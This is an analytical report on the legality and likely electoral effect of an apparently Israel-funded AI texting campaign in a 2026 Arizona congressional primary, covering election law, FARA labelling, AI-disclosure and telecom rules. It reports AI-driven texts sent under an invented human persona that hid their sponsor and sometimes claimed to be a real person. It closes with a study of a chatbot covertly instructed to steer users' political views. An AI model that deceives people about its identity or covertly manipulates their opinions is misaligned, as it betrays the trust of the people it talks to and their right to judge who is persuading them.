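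The plaintiffs in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* lost. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge and now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion for the three judges who heard the case. Kavanaugh (2011) reasoned that a country may bar foreign citizens from the activities by which it governs itself, such as voting and serving on juries, and he thought that spending money to influence voters was one of them. He added that many other democracies had similar restrictions, including the plaintiffs' home countries, Canada and Israel. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012 without hearing argument.

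Kavanaugh upheld the ban but limited it. He wrote that the statute "does not bar foreign nationals from issue advocacy", meaning speech that doesn't expressly call for a particular candidate's election or defeat. Foreign nationals could not escape the ban just by avoiding the word "vote", because it also covered the "functional equivalent" of express advocacy. A message is the functional equivalent if a reasonable person could only take it as an appeal to vote for or against a specific candidate.

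Kavanaugh took this test from a 2007 Supreme Court case, *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the controlling opinion that courts should judge a message by its content, not by the sender's intentions or its effect on voters. This is a serious problem for Newkirk's complaint, because targeting is evidence of intention. If SparkFire's records showed that someone had picked Democrats in the 4th District and texted them heavily until 21 July, that would support Newkirk's account of what Israel was doing, but it would not make a question about Israel a request for a vote.

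An Arizona court might not accept Kavanaugh's reading. Neither plaintiff had asked to run issue messages, so the judges could have decided the case without saying whether the ban covered them. When the Supreme Court affirms a ruling without an opinion, it endorses the result but not necessarily the reasoning. Martin (2026), in *Regulating Foreign Political Advocacy*, points out that the judges barely explained this part of the decision, and that it fits badly with the statute's ban on electioneering communications, some of which are issue messages. In *Part II*, the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes most limits on political speech, reads the opinion as leaving that part of the ban in force. Still, Kavanaugh's reading has stood since 2011, and a firm that kept to issue messages could reasonably have relied on it.

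### The tests

The FEC's definition of express advocacy, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Expressly advocating* (2011), has two parts. The first covers phrases that qualify more or less automatically, including "re-elect your Congressman", "Smith for Congress" and "vote against Old Hickory". Lawyers call these "magic words".

A message without magic words can still qualify if a reasonable person could only read it as supporting or opposing a candidate's election. The reader may give limited weight to outside events, such as how soon the election is. But the electoral part of the message must be "unmistakable, unambiguous, and suggestive of only one meaning", according to the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Expressly advocating*. The message doesn't qualify if reasonable people could disagree about whether it encourages a vote or some other action.

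An electioneering communication refers to a clearly identified federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election and can reach at least 50,000 people in the district. It doesn't have to call for a vote, even indirectly. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electioneering communication* limits the term to "broadcast, cable, or satellite" communications and exempts telephone communications, so a text message can't qualify, whatever it says about a candidate.

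### Three texts

Suppose that in early July 2026 a Democrat in Tempe got the same opening text from "John" that Jessica had received in Alabama, asking for a moment to chat about Israel. The text contains no magic words and nothing about an election for a reasonable person to interpret. The spending ban would not stop Israel from paying for it, although the text might still need a FARA label.

Suppose John goes on to criticise Newkirk in this invented message: "Noah Kai Newkirk wants an arms embargo on Israel while Iran is threatening it. Police arrested him at a senator's office over Gaza. What do you think of that?" This message is much harder to classify. It names a candidate just before the vote, and most people would guess that the sender wanted him to lose. But John asks for an opinion, doesn't mention the election and attacks a position that many people hold, so a court would probably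 treat the text as an issue message.

Newkirk's lawyers would have one good argument against that conclusion. Critics of a sitting member of Congress can say they want to change how the member votes, and a text criticising Stanton before the House voted on Massie's amendment on 15 July would obviously have had that purpose. Newkirk held no office, so it is less clear what recipients were supposed to do about his views, apart from voting against him. If the text also called him unfit for Congress, it would look even more like an appeal to voters.

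As an example of how far issue messages can go, Martin cites a 2016 Russian-funded online advertisement that called Hillary Clinton, then running for president, "the co-author of Obama's anti-police and anti-constitutional propaganda". Martin considers it an issue message because it didn't call for Clinton's defeat.

A text reading "Vote for Greg Stanton on 21 July" would be a simpler case. "Vote for" is on the FEC's list, and Israel could not lawfully pay for the message. As a registered agent of Israel, Clock Tower X could hardly claim not to know where the money came from. SparkFire would also have trouble claiming this if the sender's statement that it was working "on behalf of the State of Israel" came from SparkFire's own instructions to the software.

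The results differ more between a phone and a television than many voters would expect:

| Message | Could Israel pay to text it? | Could Israel pay to broadcast it in the district in early July? |
|---|---|---|
| The opening alone | Yes | Yes |
| The opening and criticism of Newkirk | Probably | No |
| "Vote for Greg Stanton" | No | No |

### What would change the answer

The published texts all belong in the first row. A screenshot of a message that named Stanton or Newkirk would move the case to the second row, and a screenshot of a message that called for a vote would move it to the third.

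Express advocacy might have come only later in a conversation. SparkFire's software adapts its replies to what people write, and someone in Tempe could have asked it which candidate was better for Israel. If it had replied that Stanton was and that people should vote for him, that would have been express advocacy, even if nobody at SparkFire had planned it.

It would be harder to show that Israel had made an unlawful expenditure. An expenditure has to be "for the purpose of influencing" an election, and the rule against helping applies only to those who help knowingly. One stray reply among thousands would be weak evidence of purpose or knowledge. The case would be strong if the software was instructed to steer people towards Stanton, but an instruction to stay away from elections would help the contractors.

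A link with Stanton's campaign could also change the legal position. The law treats spending that an outsider coordinates with a candidate as a contribution to the candidate, and the ban covers contributions separately. However, texts that never mention a candidate might not meet the FEC's detailed tests for coordination. A gift of data would be a simpler violation. SparkFire recorded people's views on Israel, and a list of sympathetic voters in the district would have been worth money to Stanton. Giving his campaign the list for free could have been a gift of a "thing of value". There is no evidence that anyone gave the campaign such a list.

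### Whether the exception is too wide

Campaign finance reformers have objected to Kavanaugh's reading for years. The Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* argues that he narrowed a broadly worded ban so much that foreign governments can secretly spend millions, as long as they avoid phrases like "Vote for Clinton".

Martin thinks the distinction between express advocacy and issue messages is often artificial. He doubts that a group advertising for lower taxes only wants to educate the public, since the implied message is to vote for candidates who would cut them. Similarly, a voter whom "John" persuaded in early July to support military aid would have had one more reason to prefer Stanton.

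The objection is stronger against a government than it was against Bluman and Steiman, who lived and worked in New York. Foreigners inside the United States have some free speech rights, and Martin suggests the judges may have narrowed the ban to avoid a difficult question about those rights. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that foreigners abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so judges would not need the same caution for Israel's sake.

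The free speech reply is that Americans have a right to hear what foreigners say. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda sent from abroad, because it burdened the recipients. Martin, who favours some regulation, accepts that limits on foreign issue messages would similarly burden Americans' rights. He quotes the legal scholars Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, who write that foreign nationals "have important contributions to make to American political debates". A rule that stopped Israel from paying for arguments about military aid would presumably stop Ukraine from doing the same.

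Martin also surveyed 1,568 Americans of voting age. Each saw one invented political advertisement, with either a foreign or an American sponsor, and rated how much they would value the information as a voter. A sizable number valued the foreign advertisements at least moderately, and average ratings did not differ significantly between foreign and American sponsors. This is some evidence that voters want to hear from foreigners, but we can't infer much from it about Friends for Peace, because Martin deliberately made his advertisements factual and informative, unlike the video about Gaza that "John" sent Jessica.

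Not all defenses of the ban would extend to issue messages. In *Contextualizing Corruption*, Ringhand (2023) argues that the judges in *Bluman* reached the right result for the wrong reasons. She notes that the Supreme Court generally doesn't accept campaign speech's effect on voters, as opposed to candidates, as a reason for governments to restrict it. Martin describes her as more concerned that foreign money could corrupt elected officials. On that view, an advertisement urging a vote for Stanton could make him feel obliged to Israel. A text that never mentions him is less likely to do so, even if it changes many people's minds about Israel.

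No court has settled whether Congress could close the gap. Kavanaugh wrote that his opinion did not decide the question and "should not be read to support such bans". In a related dispute, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit lifted an order blocking an Ohio law against foreign spending on ballot measures, but left the lower court to decide whether the First Amendment allows a state to ban foreign spending on issues as well as candidates.

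Martin proposes capping how much foreigners may spend on issue messages and requiring them to disclose that spending, without banning the messages. This seems to suit the Friends for Peace texts better than a total ban. American politicians argue for the alliance with Israel all the time, so the recipients who spoke to reporters had little reason to fear the argument itself and much more reason to object that "John" hid who was making it.

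### Who could enforce the federal ban

The FEC could not have acted on Newkirk's allegation during the campaign. It has six seats and needs at least four commissioners for most important business, including opening an investigation. It lost that quorum in the spring of 2025, before Clock Tower X had registered as Israel's agent, and later fell to two members. By May 2026 it still could not investigate, issue fines or give formal legal advice, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). Newkirk may have gone to a state official for this reason, although he doesn't seem to have said so.

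By December, the FEC was close to regaining a quorum. Trump had nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February. The Senate Rules Committee advanced them on a party-line vote on 1 December, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The full Senate was expected to vote on the evening of 7 December. *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, by the campaign reform group Issue One, was released before that vote but treats their confirmation as done.

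Even with a quorum, the FEC would be unlikely to reach a complaint about the texts soon. More than 300 enforcement matters had built up, and about a third were nearing the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Texts sent in the summer of 2026 would not reach that limit until 2031, so older cases are more urgent. Opening an investigation takes four votes, so a commission of two Republicans and two Democrats would have to be unanimous.

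The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations even when the FEC lacks a quorum. Prosecutors can also demand records such as SparkFire's list of recipients. There is no public sign that they have done so.

To convict anyone, prosecutors would have to prove more than that the texts were unlawful. Kavanaugh warned in *Bluman* that the government would also have to show that the defendant knew the law. He was thinking partly of foreigners who had never heard of the ban. Parscale, who managed a presidential campaign, could not easily plead ignorance of it, but he could cite *Bluman* and say he believed issue messages were legal. That would be a strong defence unless prosecutors found messages about the candidates. Israel would be harder still to prosecute, because foreign governments generally have immunity in American courts.

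### What Arizona could do

Mayes could not have filled the gap in the federal ban by applying a stricter Arizona limit on foreign spending to Newkirk's primary, because it was a race for Congress. Section 30143 of title 52 gives federal campaign finance law priority over state law "with respect to election to Federal office". The FEC reads this as overriding state rules on contributions, spending and financial reports in federal races. States can still punish crimes such as ballot theft and voting fraud, but neither resembles what Friends for Peace did.

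Section 16-1021 of the Arizona Revised Statutes lets the attorney general enforce the state's election code through civil and criminal cases in elections for state office, the legislature and the higher state courts, and on statewide ballot measures. It gives county, city and town attorneys that power in local elections. The section does not list US House seats, which leaves a gap in her powers under the code.

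The omission doesn't stop an attorney general from prosecuting ordinary crimes connected with a federal election. In 2024 Mayes's office brought charges of fraud and forgery over the false slate of Arizona electors for Trump in 2020. But she would first have to identify a crime that the texts involved, and using a false name in a political conversation is not normally a crime.

Arizona's two laws about AI in elections might seem to cover Newkirk's complaint. The legislature passed both in 2024, a few months after calls in New Hampshire imitated President Biden's voice. Section 16-1023 concerns "digital impersonation", and section 16-1024 concerns deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos made or altered with software.

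Neither law is "particularly strict", according to the Arizona Capitol Times. The deepfake law requires a label on manipulated content posted within 90 days of an election, and a candidate can ask a judge to fine the creator $10 for each day it stays online without one. The impersonation law lets a candidate ask a judge to declare a photo or video fake, but the judge can't order its removal.

Both laws deal with deception about what a candidate has said or done. In the spring of 2026, Mark Finchem, a Republican state senator, made two posts with AI images of Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, being led away in handcuffs and standing before an angry judge. Only one post had a clear AI label. Altimari and McIntire give examples from other states in *At the Races*, including a fake video of James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, singing in a dress.

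The Friends for Peace texts don't depict a candidate, and "John" is an invented person. Newkirk probably received his texts within the 90-day pre-primary period, which began on 22 April, but he has never suggested that they imitated him or Stanton. Neither law requires a label on ordinary AI-written text, so it makes no difference that software helped write the messages.

Another congressional candidate, Republican former state legislator Joseph Chaplik, did invoke these laws that July. He sued over a political action committee's attack advertisements, saying they misstated his voting record and broke Arizona's laws about AI images. Fischer (2026), in *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC's attack ads*, reported the suit on 15 July, six days before the primary.

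Chaplik could bring his case without waiting for Mayes because the advertisements he complained about attacked him and, he said, used AI images unlawfully. Newkirk had no comparable message to show a judge. Chaplik's opponents could argue that federal law overrides Arizona's AI rules in a race for Congress, though a law about faked images has less to do with campaign finance than a spending limit does.

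The attorney general enforces the state's consumer fraud law, which lets her demand documents and testimony during an investigation. She would need these to learn whom SparkFire had texted. But the law covers deception only in connection with the sale or advertisement of "merchandise", which includes goods, property and services. Friends for Peace was trying to change people's opinions of Israel and, as far as anyone has reported, never tried to sell them anything.

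## Whether the messages had to say who paid for them

The Friends for Peace texts probably broke FARA's rule that foreign agents must label their material. The rule covers political material of any kind, so it would apply to the texts even if nobody at Clock Tower X knew about the Arizona primary. But only the federal government can enforce FARA, and it has shown little interest in cases like this one since early 2025.

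### What FARA requires

Congress passed FARA in 1938 to expose foreign propaganda rather than ban it. Foreign attempts to influence American policy and opinion are legal "if they are transparent", according to a Justice Department brochure quoted in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Saul Ewing.

An agent must register within ten days of taking on the work and before doing any of it. The agent files its contract, swears under penalty of perjury that the registration form is accurate, and reports on its activities and money every six months, according to the law firm Covington's *Department of Justice Proposes Major Changes to FARA Regulations* (2025).

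Clock Tower X registered and filed its contracts, but it did not mention the texts in its June 2026 form, which includes a question about "the means to be employed" in political activities. It answered a broader question about its work with only "Activities consistent with the registration".

SparkFire may have had to register too. In November 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen and the Quincy Institute sent the Justice Department a complaint letter about 14 to 18 social media influencers whom Israel was paying through Havas and the firm Bridges Partners. Public Citizen's *FARA Complaint Alleges U.S-Based Social Media Influencers Are Acting as Agents* argues that the influencers were foreign agents because they worked at Israel's direction, even though the money passed through two companies. SparkFire's position looks similar. No one has reported that it registered, although eight individuals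 filed short forms under Clock Tower X's registration between mid-May and the end of July, and some of them could work for SparkFire.

FARA's other two duties, in section 614 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, cover the material an agent distributes. The agent must send the Justice Department a copy within 48 hours of starting to distribute it. The agent must also include a "conspicuous statement" naming itself and its foreign client and mentioning that the department has more information. Clock Tower X usually labels its material "distributed by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel" and adds a sentence about the department.

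### Fitting the label into a conversation

Clock Tower X's label would have fitted in the same message as the opening text that "John" sent Jessica in Alabama, though it would have made the text more expensive to send. The label has 165 characters and the text has 140, so with a space between them they come to 306. A standard text message holds 160 characters, but a phone network would carry the longer text as two linked parts, and most phones would show it as one message.

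The rule for replies is less clear. A label on every message would make a conversation almost unreadable, and section 614 does not specify whether a three-day exchange is one piece of material or dozens. A sensible reading would require a label on the first message and again whenever the sender passes on a video or an article. People would then know who was writing before they decided whether to answer.

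The 48-hour filing rule is harder to apply to replies that software writes for one person, because it covers only printed matter and anything else that the agent expects to reach two or more people. SparkFire sent the opening text in bulk, so the rule clearly covers it, but it might not cover a reply written for Jessica alone. The labelling rule has no such limit, so a reply that did not have to be filed could still need a label.

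In June, Clock Tower X filed an email with a placeholder for each recipient's first name. The firm could have filed the opening text in the same way, along with any prepared arguments and the instructions given to the software.

The Justice Department's regulations are little help because it last updated them in 2007. They require printed material to carry the label at the beginning, but material in other forms has to be "accompanied by" it. Clock Tower X could argue that this looser wording allows the label to appear on a linked page.

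The Department of Justice (2025) proposed clearer rules on 2 January of that year. Before drafting them, it had asked the public how to label online material. Two commenters wanted it to address electronic forms such as instant messages, and several opposed requiring a label on every digital message because that would keep agents from using platforms that allow only short messages. The department decided that the rules should cover material however an agent sends it. The label would normally go at the beginning, in the same language as the material, and would have to name the client's country. If a website left too little room for the label, the agent could post an image of it.

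The general rule would apparently cover text messages, so "John" would have had to identify Israel at the start. The Spanish texts that some people received would have needed a label in Spanish. Videos sent by text would need the label at both the beginning and the end, according to *DOJ Finally Publishes Proposed Revisions to FARA Regulations*, a summary on the legal website FARA.us.

The proposed rule is not in force. Covington's *DOJ Withdraws Dozens of Regulatory Actions, Keeps FARA NPRM* (2025) reports that the department dropped more than fifty other planned regulations in September 2025 but kept this one. It also notes that the existing rules on online material have long confused people. By May 2026, Saul Ewing thought new rules were unlikely soon.

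### What Clock Tower X labelled

Clock Tower X labelled a lot of other material. On 15 January 2026, about a week after Jessica's first text arrived, it filed pages from Paxpoint with the label at the foot (Clock Tower X, 2026). The label also appears in an email about Iran, *This is how we keep America safe* (Clock Tower X, 2026), and twice in the June email. Even the filed copies of an advertisement with a four-word slogan, *Strong Allies. Safer America* (Clock Tower X, 2026), carry the full label.

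| Material | How the filed or published copy identifies Israel | Date of filing |
|---|---|---|
| Paxpoint web pages | Label on the page | 15 January |
| Emails | Label in the body of the email | 29 May and 28 June |
| Allies for Peace YouTube channel | Label on the copy of the channel page | 28 June |
| Advertisements | Label on each copy | 3 August |
| Social media posts | Label on the cover page, but missing from the wording of most posts | 9 August |
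| Text conversations | Usually not at all, with one known admission | No filing known |

The copies may differ from what the public saw, because Clock Tower X may have added some labels when it prepared them for the department. The evidence is least clear for the social media posts, which went out under names such as Justorium and Allyvia and included questions such as whether Netanyahu was a war criminal or "being unfairly targeted". Their text rarely includes the label, but the label may have appeared in the pictures or on the accounts' profiles.

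No script for the text conversations has turned up in Clock Tower X's filings. The filings from January, March, June and August contain web pages, emails, videos and posts. The closest thing to a text in them is the name "Friends for Peace" in the footer of Fact Signal. A script could still be somewhere in the files, since the firm's numbered filings of material had reached 170 by early August, but neither Responsible Statecraft nor The Intercept mentions one, and both examined the campaign closely.

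Clock Tower X seems to have taken the 48-hour rule seriously by July, when it filed material every second day from the 6th to the 30th, according to a Department of Justice list. Its filings had been less regular before then, with ten arriving on 2 June and none between 21 and 28 June. The copy of the email about Iran was printed on 23 April, and the department received it 36 days later. If the firm was already sending that email to the public in April, it filed the copy very late, but the printout could have been a test.

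A later filing was more clearly late. On the afternoon of Sunday 9 August, Clock Tower X submitted a batch that included an email, Allies for Peace's *Stand Together for Truth* (2026), and social media posts from the previous Thursday and Friday. The first post had gone out at 8.12 on Thursday morning and was due by Saturday morning, so it was filed more than a day late unless Clock Tower X had already submitted the posts separately. That is a small lapse compared with leaving a campaign of millions of texts unlabelled.

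### The case that the texts broke the rule, and the defences

A lawyer who specialises in FARA, and who asked not to be named, told Responsible Statecraft that the label belonged "within the contents of the texts" if Clock Tower X was behind them, because the public "has a right to know who is contacting them". The Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front* repeats this view but quotes the same interview, so both sources rely on one person's opinion. The wording of section 614 supports that opinion, since it requires the statement to be placed "in" the material.

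Parscale has not publicly explained why the texts had no label. When the Washington Examiner asked about his websites, he said that his filings showed he was "committed to transparency and compliance with the law". That reply addresses registration but not the missing label. The labelling rule is meant to inform people who have no reason to look up a filing.

He could also argue that the linked pages carried the label. Allyvia and Allies for Peace both disclose Israel's role, and the regulation allows some material to be "accompanied by" a label. But the opening text Jessica received had no link, and neither did the questions that followed until she mentioned X. The Intercept pointed out that on some of the websites, a person who followed a link would have to scroll to the bottom to find the label.

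Few people seem to have followed the links anyway. In a filing of 28 June, Clock Tower X (2026) included a copy of the Allies for Peace YouTube channel showing each video's view count. "Tunnels", which "Sara" had sent by text, had about 8,100 views after five months. The most popular video shown had 12,000, and most had fewer than 150. The texts reached millions of phones, so nearly everyone who received one would have missed a label that appeared only after they followed a link.

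Section 614 has no exception for senders who identify their source only when asked, which weakens another possible defence, that the sender told people who asked. In one conversation the sender admitted to working for Clock Tower X and Israel, but the software, or whoever was using it, did not always answer such questions frankly. Nate got only a link to Allyvia, and Ynet reports that the sender tried to convince Beth Surdut he was a real person.

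Clock Tower X's best argument may be that the opening text was not "informational material" because it was only a request for a person's views. FARA doesn't define the term. The department's proposal would tie it to attempts to influence the public on American policy or a foreign government's interests, and a request for a moment to chat is not such an attempt on its face. This argument might excuse the first message, but not the later one in which "John" plainly made Israel's case by telling Jessica that much of the content about Gaza on X was fake.

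A free speech defense is unlikely to help the firm. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), a California state senator wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain without the Justice Department calling them "political propaganda", the term FARA then used. The Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that the law did not stop anyone from showing the films and only gave viewers more information about their origin. Congress has since replaced "propaganda" with the milder "informational materials", which further weakens a free speech objection to the label.

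### Who can enforce FARA

The lawyer who spoke to Responsible Statecraft expected any action to begin with a letter of inquiry asking Clock Tower X to comply. If it refused, the Justice Department could ask a federal court for an injunction ordering the firm to stop sending unlabelled texts or to correct its filings. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. Saul Ewing gives the maximum penalty for a labelling offence as six months in prison and a $5,000 fine, compared with five years and $250,000 for the most serious violations of FARA.

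A conviction requires proof that the defendant knew the law prohibited the conduct. Clock Tower X would struggle to deny knowing about the label, since it put the label on hundreds of web pages. But it could still argue that it believed the linked pages satisfied the rule, and the vague 2007 regulations would make that claim harder to disprove.

The Justice Department has also narrowed its criminal enforcement of FARA. In a memo on 5 February 2025, Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA cases only over conduct "similar to more traditional espionage". She told the department's FARA Unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance, and disbanded a task force on foreign influence. Prosecutors brought no significant new FARA cases that year. They cited the memo when they dropped foreign-agent charges against Henry Cuellar, a Democratic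 congressman accused of taking bribes from Azerbaijan.

The memo makes a prosecution very unlikely under the present policy, because an unlabelled text about Israel is not much like espionage. It still allows a letter or an injunction, the kind of civil enforcement Bondi said she wanted. Israel had reason to expect leniency even before the memo. The Quincy Institute describes a leaked Israeli legal memo from 2018, which noted that the United States had in the past applied FARA to hostile countries.

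No public action against Clock Tower X over the texts is known as of early December 2026. The department may have written to the firm privately. Clock Tower X amended its registration on 7 June and 14 July, but agents often file amendments for routine reasons, and the June amendment came with the new contract.

Delay matters more for an injunction than for a prosecution. Ordering a firm to label its texts has no effect once it has stopped sending them. In a 2024 case about the casino owner Steve Wynn, the federal appeals court in Washington also held that the duty to register ends when the work for the foreign client ends. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could still charge someone over texts sent in 2026.

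Neither Newkirk nor Mayes could take Clock Tower X to court under FARA, because the law doesn't let private citizens sue and leaves enforcement to the US attorney general. But anyone can send a complaint to the FARA Unit, as Public Citizen did. A complaint there about missing labels would have been easier for Newkirk to prove than his complaint to Mayes about election interference.

### Rules on automated texting

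Another federal law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, bars anyone from using an "automatic telephone dialing system" to call a mobile phone without the owner's consent, except in an emergency. Courts have generally treated texts as calls. Recipients can sue for $500 a message, or up to $1,500 if the sender broke the law knowingly, so a campaign that sent millions of unlawful texts would face ruinous damages.

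The law probably doesn't cover these messages, although it applies to phones in Arizona and to political messages. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), ruling that a system counts as an automatic dialler only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers it contacts. Noah Duguid had received security alerts by text about a Facebook account he did not have. He lost because Facebook was texting numbers linked to particular accounts.

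The federal appeals court that covers Arizona went further in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022). It held that the generator must create the phone numbers, and that using it to choose the order in which to contact people on an existing list isn't enough. If SparkFire worked from a list bought from data brokers, as the privacy lawyer Megan Iorio suggested, it did not need recipients' consent under this part of the law. A recipient would have the best chance with evidence that the system generated numbers at random, but the sender told people that their numbers came from public sources.

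Using AI to write the texts does not change this. In February 2024, soon after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones, ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice. Calls to mobile phones that use such a voice therefore need consent, whatever dialler places them. But the rule applies to voices, and in *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023) the appeals court for Arizona had already held that an ordinary text message has no "voice" in the law's sense, because nobody can hear it.

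In August 2024, the FCC proposed a definition of AI-generated calls that included texts written by language models. Under the proposal, a company asking for consent to send automatically dialled texts would have had to mention that AI might write some of them. The FCC does not appear to have adopted it. The proposal would have done little for people like Surdut anyway, since a sender that doesn't need consent would have no consent request to put the disclosure in.

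The national Do Not Call list is no better, because it restricts attempts to sell things and Friends for Peace was not selling anything.

Phone companies' rules, which are conditions of using their networks rather than laws, may have had more effect on the campaign. Since 2023 the main American carriers have required businesses that send texts by computer from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register. The sender has to give its legal name, describe its purpose, submit sample messages and explain how recipients agreed to hear from it. Carriers can block senders that do not register.

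Registration usually involves a website with published terms for text messages, which may be why the footers of Fact Signal and Paxpoint link to mobile terms. If someone did register the Friends for Peace texts, the application should show which company was responsible and what it told the carriers about consent and the planned content of the messages. Recipients don't see this information on their phones, but Mayes or the Justice Department could try to obtain it.

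### Laws that make bots identify themselves

Since July 2019, California law has prohibited using a bot to mislead a person in the state about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive that person in order to sell something or "influence a vote in an election". Using a bot that clearly discloses what it is does not break the law.

The law protects only people in California, so someone in Tempe could not rely on it. The campaign's recipients in California would not have a strong case either. The published texts do not ask for anyone's vote, and the law covers bots on public websites and apps, which may not include private text messages. It also defines a bot as an account whose activity is all, or nearly all, automated. SparkFire says its employees take part throughout the conversations, which would be a useful defence if it could show that they do more than watch.

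Arizona does not appear to have a general law requiring chatbots to be identified as chatbots. Laws in Utah and Maine deal with chatbots used in business. California and North Dakota have begun to apply disclosure rules to campaigns, but those rules do not apply in Arizona.

Even a strict bot law would have required only that Newkirk be told software was writing to him. A message could satisfy most such laws by saying "I am an AI assistant with Friends for Peace", without mentioning Israel. The FARA label would name Israel but would not disclose the use of AI. Surdut, who did not want to talk to a machine, would have needed both disclosures.

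## The July 2026 vote and whether the messages could have changed it

Stanton won the primary on 21 July 2026 by 14,007 votes, with 35,551 (62.3 per cent) to Newkirk's 21,544. The Friends for Peace texts almost certainly did not decide the outcome, because even generous assumptions about how many people answered them and changed their minds give a number well below that margin.

The first results gave Stanton 68.1 per cent and Newkirk 31.9, according to JTA, and Newkirk gained ground as officials counted the remaining votes. Maricopa County posted its final results within six days, and its supervisors approved them on 3 August, Axios (2026) reported.

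Arizona counties usually release results from early ballots first, so the ballots that helped Newkirk probably came from people who voted late. Those people had more time to receive a text. If a burst of messages just before the election had turned many voters against Newkirk, the late ballots should have been worse for him than the early ones. His apparent gains among late voters don't mean the texts backfired, since younger and more left-wing Democrats tend to vote late anyway.

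Turnout was low. Maricopa County's *Supervisor's Message* (2026) puts it at nearly 27 per cent of the county's eligible registered voters. The 57,095 people who voted in Stanton's race were about a fifth of the district's eligible Democrats and independents.

In November Stanton beat the Republican, Zuhdi Jasser, by 62.4 per cent to 35.2.

### Two polls from interested parties

Only two polls of the primary seem to have been published, both from sides with a stake in the race. Stanton released the first, and the second came from A Fight Worth Having, a group that backed Newkirk.

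| | Stanton | Newkirk | Undecided | Stanton's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM3 Research, 27–29 June, released by Stanton | 56% | 23% | 21% | 33 points |
| Braun Research, 6–8 July, for A Fight Worth Having | 46% | 38% | 17% | 8 points |
| Final count | 62.3% | 37.7% | | Just under 25 points |

Excluding undecided voters, Stanton led by about 42 points in his own poll and by about 10 in the other. The final margin was roughly halfway between the two.

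The polls are poor evidence that Stanton's lead collapsed in nine days and then recovered, which would leave room for some late influence on his behalf. One poll sampled registered voters and the other likely voters, and campaigns tend to publish polls that make them look good. Each poll surveyed a little over 420 people, which gives a margin of error of 4.9 points on each candidate's share and nearly twice that on the gap between them. Dayen wondered why an incumbent who was 33 points ahead would publish a poll, and guessed that Stanton wanted to calm his supporters or discourage donors from giving to Newkirk.

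The Braun poll's one encouraging finding for Newkirk was that he led by 41 per cent to 30 among people who had not yet voted, about half the electorate. This is based on only about 210 interviews, but it fits the way the count moved towards him. He needed a much bigger lead among late voters than he got.

Neither poll is known to have asked whether people had received texts about Israel.

### Stanton's other advantages

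Stanton had several advantages over Newkirk without any help from Israel. He had been mayor of Phoenix and had won four congressional elections, and in his own poll 70 per cent of voters viewed him favourably. Newkirk had never run for Congress and had entered the race only in March.

The gap in money was just as wide. By the end of June, Stanton had spent $1.1 million and still had $2 million in the bank, while Newkirk had spent about $60,000. Dayen reports that less than 5 per cent of Stanton's money came from donors giving under $200, and more than $600,000 came from corporate PACs.

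Outside groups then added to Stanton's lead. The Copper Courier's *Arizona primary results* names two of them: Think Big, which the AI industry funds, and Protect Progress, which supports cryptocurrency. Together they spent more than $250,000 for him in July. Most of that was evidently the $227,000 from Leading the Future's affiliate, which was one and a half times what Newkirk had raised by the end of June. If texts changed votes in this primary, the pro-Stanton texts this money paid for are more likely to have done so than the ones about Israel.

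The left was not united behind Newkirk either. Our Revolution told Axios that it had about 20,000 members in the district and was urging them to support him. He received only slightly more votes than that, so either many members did not vote for him or few other people did. Representative Adelita Grijalva, the only other Arizona candidate the group had endorsed, backed Stanton.

Newkirk also lost the endorsement of the Young Democrats of Arizona in early July, during the final weeks of the campaign. The group cited "concerning patterns of behavior" but did not describe them. It was apparently responding to an online article that accused him of misconduct. The Copper Courier dates the article to 2019 and reports that Newkirk calls it defamatory. Dayen says it is ten years old, that its author retracted it two years ago, and that other youth organisations rejected it. Newkirk said the Young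 Democrats had relied on a false report.

The author's retraction is a good reason to discount the article, but a voter who heard only that a youth group had dropped Newkirk may not have known about it. The news that the group had dropped him came out around 10 July, after the last published poll, so there is no measure of how many votes he lost because of it.

Other events may also have hurt Stanton, including his vote against Massie's amendment six days before the primary, so nobody can work out the effect of the texts from the result alone. The alternative is to estimate it from research on conversations with persuasive chatbots.

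### What happens when a chatbot argues with voters

The most useful experiment for judging whether the messages could have changed the vote appeared four months after the primary. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared a chatbot that slips arguments into ordinary conversations with one that argues openly.

The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search and the other features people expect, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to the system, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group kept using an ordinary chatbot. The second group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to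 everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

At the end of the study, the researchers asked everyone about a basic income of $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes on a ballot proposal. The eight weeks of hidden argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation.

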